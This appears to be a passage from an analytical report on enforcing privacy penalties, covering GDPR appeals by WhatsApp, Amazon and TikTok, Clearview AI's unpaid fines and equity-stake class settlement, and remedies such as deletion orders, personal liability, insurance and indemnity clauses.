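The WhatsApp case shows that a procedural question can take years to settle. Ireland opened its investigation in December 2018 and imposed a €225 million fine in August 2021, after the EDPB had ordered changes to the draft decision. WhatsApp challenged the Board's order in the EU's General Court, which refused to hear the case because it regarded the order as an intermediate step. In February 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed and sent the case back for a ruling on whether WhatsApp broke the law (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23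 P*, 2026). If WhatsApp paid in December 2026, the fine would be worth about €150 million in 2021 terms, discounted at 8% a year. The ruling also let Meta's appeal against its €1.2 billion fine go ahead (Newman, *Meta’s appeal against record-high GDPR fine unlocked after EU court ruling*, 2026).

Amazon has escaped its €746 million fine, at least for now, without paying any of it, but it has changed its advertising practices. According to the regulator, CNPD (2026), the Luxembourg court agreed that Amazon had no valid legal basis for its targeted advertising and noted that the company had obeyed the regulator's compliance order before the hearing.

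The regulator is working with other EU authorities on a new decision. RTL Lëtzebuerg's *No Annulatioun vu 746 Milliounen Euro Strof* (2026) reported in August that the regulator has to establish whether Amazon was at least negligent and whether the fine was proportionate, and that it has given no date. An even chance of the same fine in 2028 would be worth about €218 million in 2021 terms.

TikTok had the opposite result. The Irish High Court upheld its fine but told the regulator to reconsider the order suspending data transfers to China, according to *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). In Britain, TikTok dropped its appeal against a separate £12.7 million fine from 2023 and agreed to pay, according to *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine* (The News International, 2026). Too few large appeals have finished to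 estimate s reliably.

Legislators could charge interest or require a deposit to remove the reward for delay without restricting appeals. In EU competition cases, companies that appeal must pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee, and interest accrues. Google's appeal against its €4.1 billion Android fine failed in July 2026, ending an eight-year case (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google loses final appeal over record €4.1 billion EU Android fine*). Such cases can take even longer than GDPR appeals, but the company gains much less from waiting.

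### Clearview AI

The technology companies in the table could all pay if they lost. Clearview AI, an American start-up, is a harder case because it has little cash and European authorities can't easily collect what it has. Clearview copies photographs of people from public websites and social media and turns each face into a set of measurements. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back other pictures of that person, with links to their sources. After *The New York Times* exposed the company in January 2020, regulators and private plaintiffs pursued it in North America and Europe.

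France, Italy and Greece each fined Clearview AI €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview refused to pay the French fine, according to Newsio's *US surveillance and facial recognition firm Clearview AI wins GDPR appeal* (2023), and there is no public sign that it has paid the others. American courts generally don't enforce foreign fines, so a European authority can't rely on a judge in New York, where Clearview has its headquarters, to seize the money. In *60 miliard tváří*, the Czech journalist Vlačihová calls the case a test of Europe's enforcement tools and says the test is going badly.

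The dispute in Britain is over whether its law applies to Clearview. The Information Commissioner fined the company £7.5 million in May 2022 and served an enforcement notice, but a tribunal overturned both in October 2023. According to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2025), the tribunal thought Clearview's activities fell within the law's geographical reach but outside its subject matter. The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) reports that a higher tribunal largely sided with the Commissioner in October 2025, then gave Clearview permission to appeal.

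The Court of Appeal heard the case in October 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* that the judges must decide whether Clearview itself monitors people's behavior in Britain, whether its work relates to monitoring by its customers, and whether it escapes the law because those customers are foreign governments. Privacy International, a campaign group supporting the Commissioner, argues that only governments can claim this exemption, not their private contractors. More than four years after the fine, the courts were still deciding whether the Commissioner had the power to impose it.

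American plaintiffs could take Clearview to court but found that it couldn't pay. A federal court in Illinois combined eleven suits, including claims under BIPA. Hamilton (2026) explains in the appeals court's opinion, *In re Clearview AI*, that the first settlement talks failed because the company couldn't make a large immediate payment. The mediator, a retired judge, said it couldn't pay even a judgment in the tens of millions of dollars.

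The two sides then agreed that the class would receive the value of a 23% stake in Clearview if the company went public, merged or was sold. A court-appointed settlement master could instead sell the stake or, until the end of September 2027, demand 17% of the company's revenue since the judge approved the deal. The stake was worth about $51.75 million at the company's January 2024 valuation of $225 million.

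Each Illinois resident in the class would get ten shares of the settlement, each resident of California, New York or Virginia would get five, and everyone else would get one. None of the eight original class representatives accepted the settlement, and the lead lawyers replaced them with four others. The trial judge approved the deal in March 2025, but two people from the one-share group appealed.

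On July 13, 2026, the Seventh Circuit vacated the approval because all the representatives who accepted the ten-to-one ratio lived in the favored states, so nobody had bargained only for the one-share group. The court did not hold that the ratio was unfair. It sent the case back, and the parties may negotiate a new deal with proper representation.

The judges found no inherent problem with the equity payment. Clearview might never go public or find a buyer, but the alternative was probably bankruptcy, in which the class might get cents on the dollar or nothing. But they wanted the trial judge to examine the company's finances before approving a similar deal, because the class might end up receiving the revenue option.

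The judges also accepted that the settlement did nothing to stop Clearview's business. The nationwide claims were speculative, and winning an injunction would almost certainly have required a trial that could have used up the company's money. An earlier settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had already imposed a permanent injunction barring Clearview from giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with BIPA.

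The objectors complained that the settlement was "transforming victims into shareholders," since class members would receive more if Clearview grew. The stake might deter the founders of similar start-ups, because it takes nearly a quarter of the company's value from its owners. But Clearview's owners would still keep about $173 million of a $225 million company, and 77 cents of every further dollar of value, so they would have no more reason to stop scanning faces than they had before.

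### Penalties that an empty bank account can't defeat

Clearview is judgment-proof in both senses, because it lacks the cash to pay a large award in the United States and European authorities can't reach its assets. Since it doesn't pay fines of €20 million, raising them to €200 million would make no difference. Remedies that take away a company's ability to continue can hurt it even if it has little money.

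The ACLU injunction changed Clearview more visibly than any of the European fines did, though it left the company's police business intact. Clearview once sold searches to private companies, but since the ACLU settlement, at the latest, it has worked only for government agencies and their contractors. It also had to let Illinois residents opt out, and has since extended the opt-out to some other states, or stopped doing business in them, when new privacy laws required it.

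In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years, because its system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid had filed for bankruptcy two months earlier, so a fine would mostly have reduced what its creditors received.

Regulators can also order a company to delete the data it took unlawfully and the models it trained on that data. The FTC imposed this remedy on Everalbum, a photo app, in 2021. Suppose a start-up has €1 million in the bank and earns €5 million a year from an unlawful scoring model. A fine could take the €1 million, but deleting the model would cut off the €5 million a year. Clearview told the British court that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

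Deletion is a poor penalty for an employer that rents a résumé scorer, since the employer can quickly rent another. Deletion can also be far too harsh for a company that collected a small part of its training data improperly. Someone also has to check that no copies survive, which is difficult with software.

Like a fine, an order can be hard to enforce against a foreign company. One solution is to act against its local customers. Sweden fined a police authority more than $300,000 in 2021 for using Clearview, Newsio reports. A few such fines could end Clearview's business in a country even if the company ignored every order.

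Another option is to hold managers personally liable. When the Dutch authority fined Clearview, it said it would investigate whether it could fine the company's directors too. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Managers might face arrest on a trip to Europe even if the company's account is empty. Personal fines are less reliable because few managers could pay millions, and their employer or its insurer may pay for them. Personal liability could also make honest managers too cautious, so it suits deliberate violations better than mistakes about which tools a law covers.

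### When an insurer pays

Companies that can pay may still pass the cost to an insurer. In *West Bend Mutual Insurance v. Krishna Schaumburg Tan* (2021), a customer had sued a tanning salon under BIPA for sharing her fingerprint with a software vendor. The salon's ordinary business insurance covered the "publication" of private material. The Illinois Supreme Court held that sending the fingerprint to one vendor could count as publication, so the insurer had to defend the salon. Many insurers responded by excluding biometric privacy claims from their policies.

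Whether insurance weakens deterrence depends on how the insurer sets its price. Suppose a firm has a 5% chance each year of owing $5 million, and could avoid that risk by spending $60,000 on consent forms. If an insurer covers the loss and charges every customer $100,000, complying saves the firm nothing, so it violates. If the insurer instead charges $260,000 to firms without consent forms and $10,000 to firms with them, complying saves $250,000, which equals the expected loss the firm would avoid if it were uninsured. The second pricing scheme therefore preserves the full incentive to comply, and the firm pays the higher premium for violating years before any judgment.

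Compulsory insurance could make a firm comply when the threat of a penalty alone would not. In the earlier example, a 2% chance of enforcement couldn't make a firm with $1 million in assets spend $60,000 on compliance. An insurer that would have to pay the full $5 million penalty would charge that firm about $100,000 unless it complied. This works only if the insurer can check compliance, which is easy for signed forms but hard for bias in a model. Many European countries don't let insurers pay regulators' fines, so compulsory insurance is better suited to damages.

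Insurance also makes small firms more attractive to sue. A lawyer might ignore a salon with $50,000 in the bank but pursue one with a $1 million policy. The *West Bend* ruling may therefore have increased the chance of a suit while reducing what each insured employer paid. The exclusions would have the reverse effects, and may have contributed to the fall in BIPA suits in 2025. Business liability policies usually cover conduct that took place while they were in force, so older policies could still cover suits over older scans.

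### Vendors and customers

An indemnity clause is a promise in a contract to cover the other side's losses. Suppose 300 employers use the same hiring tool, and each faces an expected penalty of $10,000 a year because the tool is biased. Fixing the model would cost $600,000. No employer would pay that to avoid a $10,000 risk, and none could alter the vendor's software. If the vendor has promised to cover all 300, it faces $3 million a year and will fix the model. In this case the indemnity moves the cost of the penalties to the party that can fix the model.

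The same clause, under which the vendor covers any damages, does harm if the violation is a missing consent form. Only the employer can hand the form to its workers, and the clause leaves it little reason to do so. The vendor would have to check for signed forms, as the camera maker Samsara did when it made customers certify that their drivers had signed.

Vendors with more bargaining power can instead require the employer to cover the vendor's losses. The employer then pays for a bias it can't see or repair, and the vendor has less reason to look for it. Colorado's new law would void such a clause in a discrimination case. A vendor's indemnity is also worth only what the vendor can pay, so one from a company in Clearview's position would protect nobody.

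Companies can try to recover penalties from customers through higher prices. This is difficult with a one-time fine, since competitors that didn't pay it can keep their prices low. A recurring cost that the whole industry bears, such as higher insurance premiums, is easier to pass on. But companies that can pass on a cost still have a reason to avoid it. If every lender raises its fees by €5 to cover expected penalties, a lender that complies for €1 can keep the other €4 or undercut its rivals.
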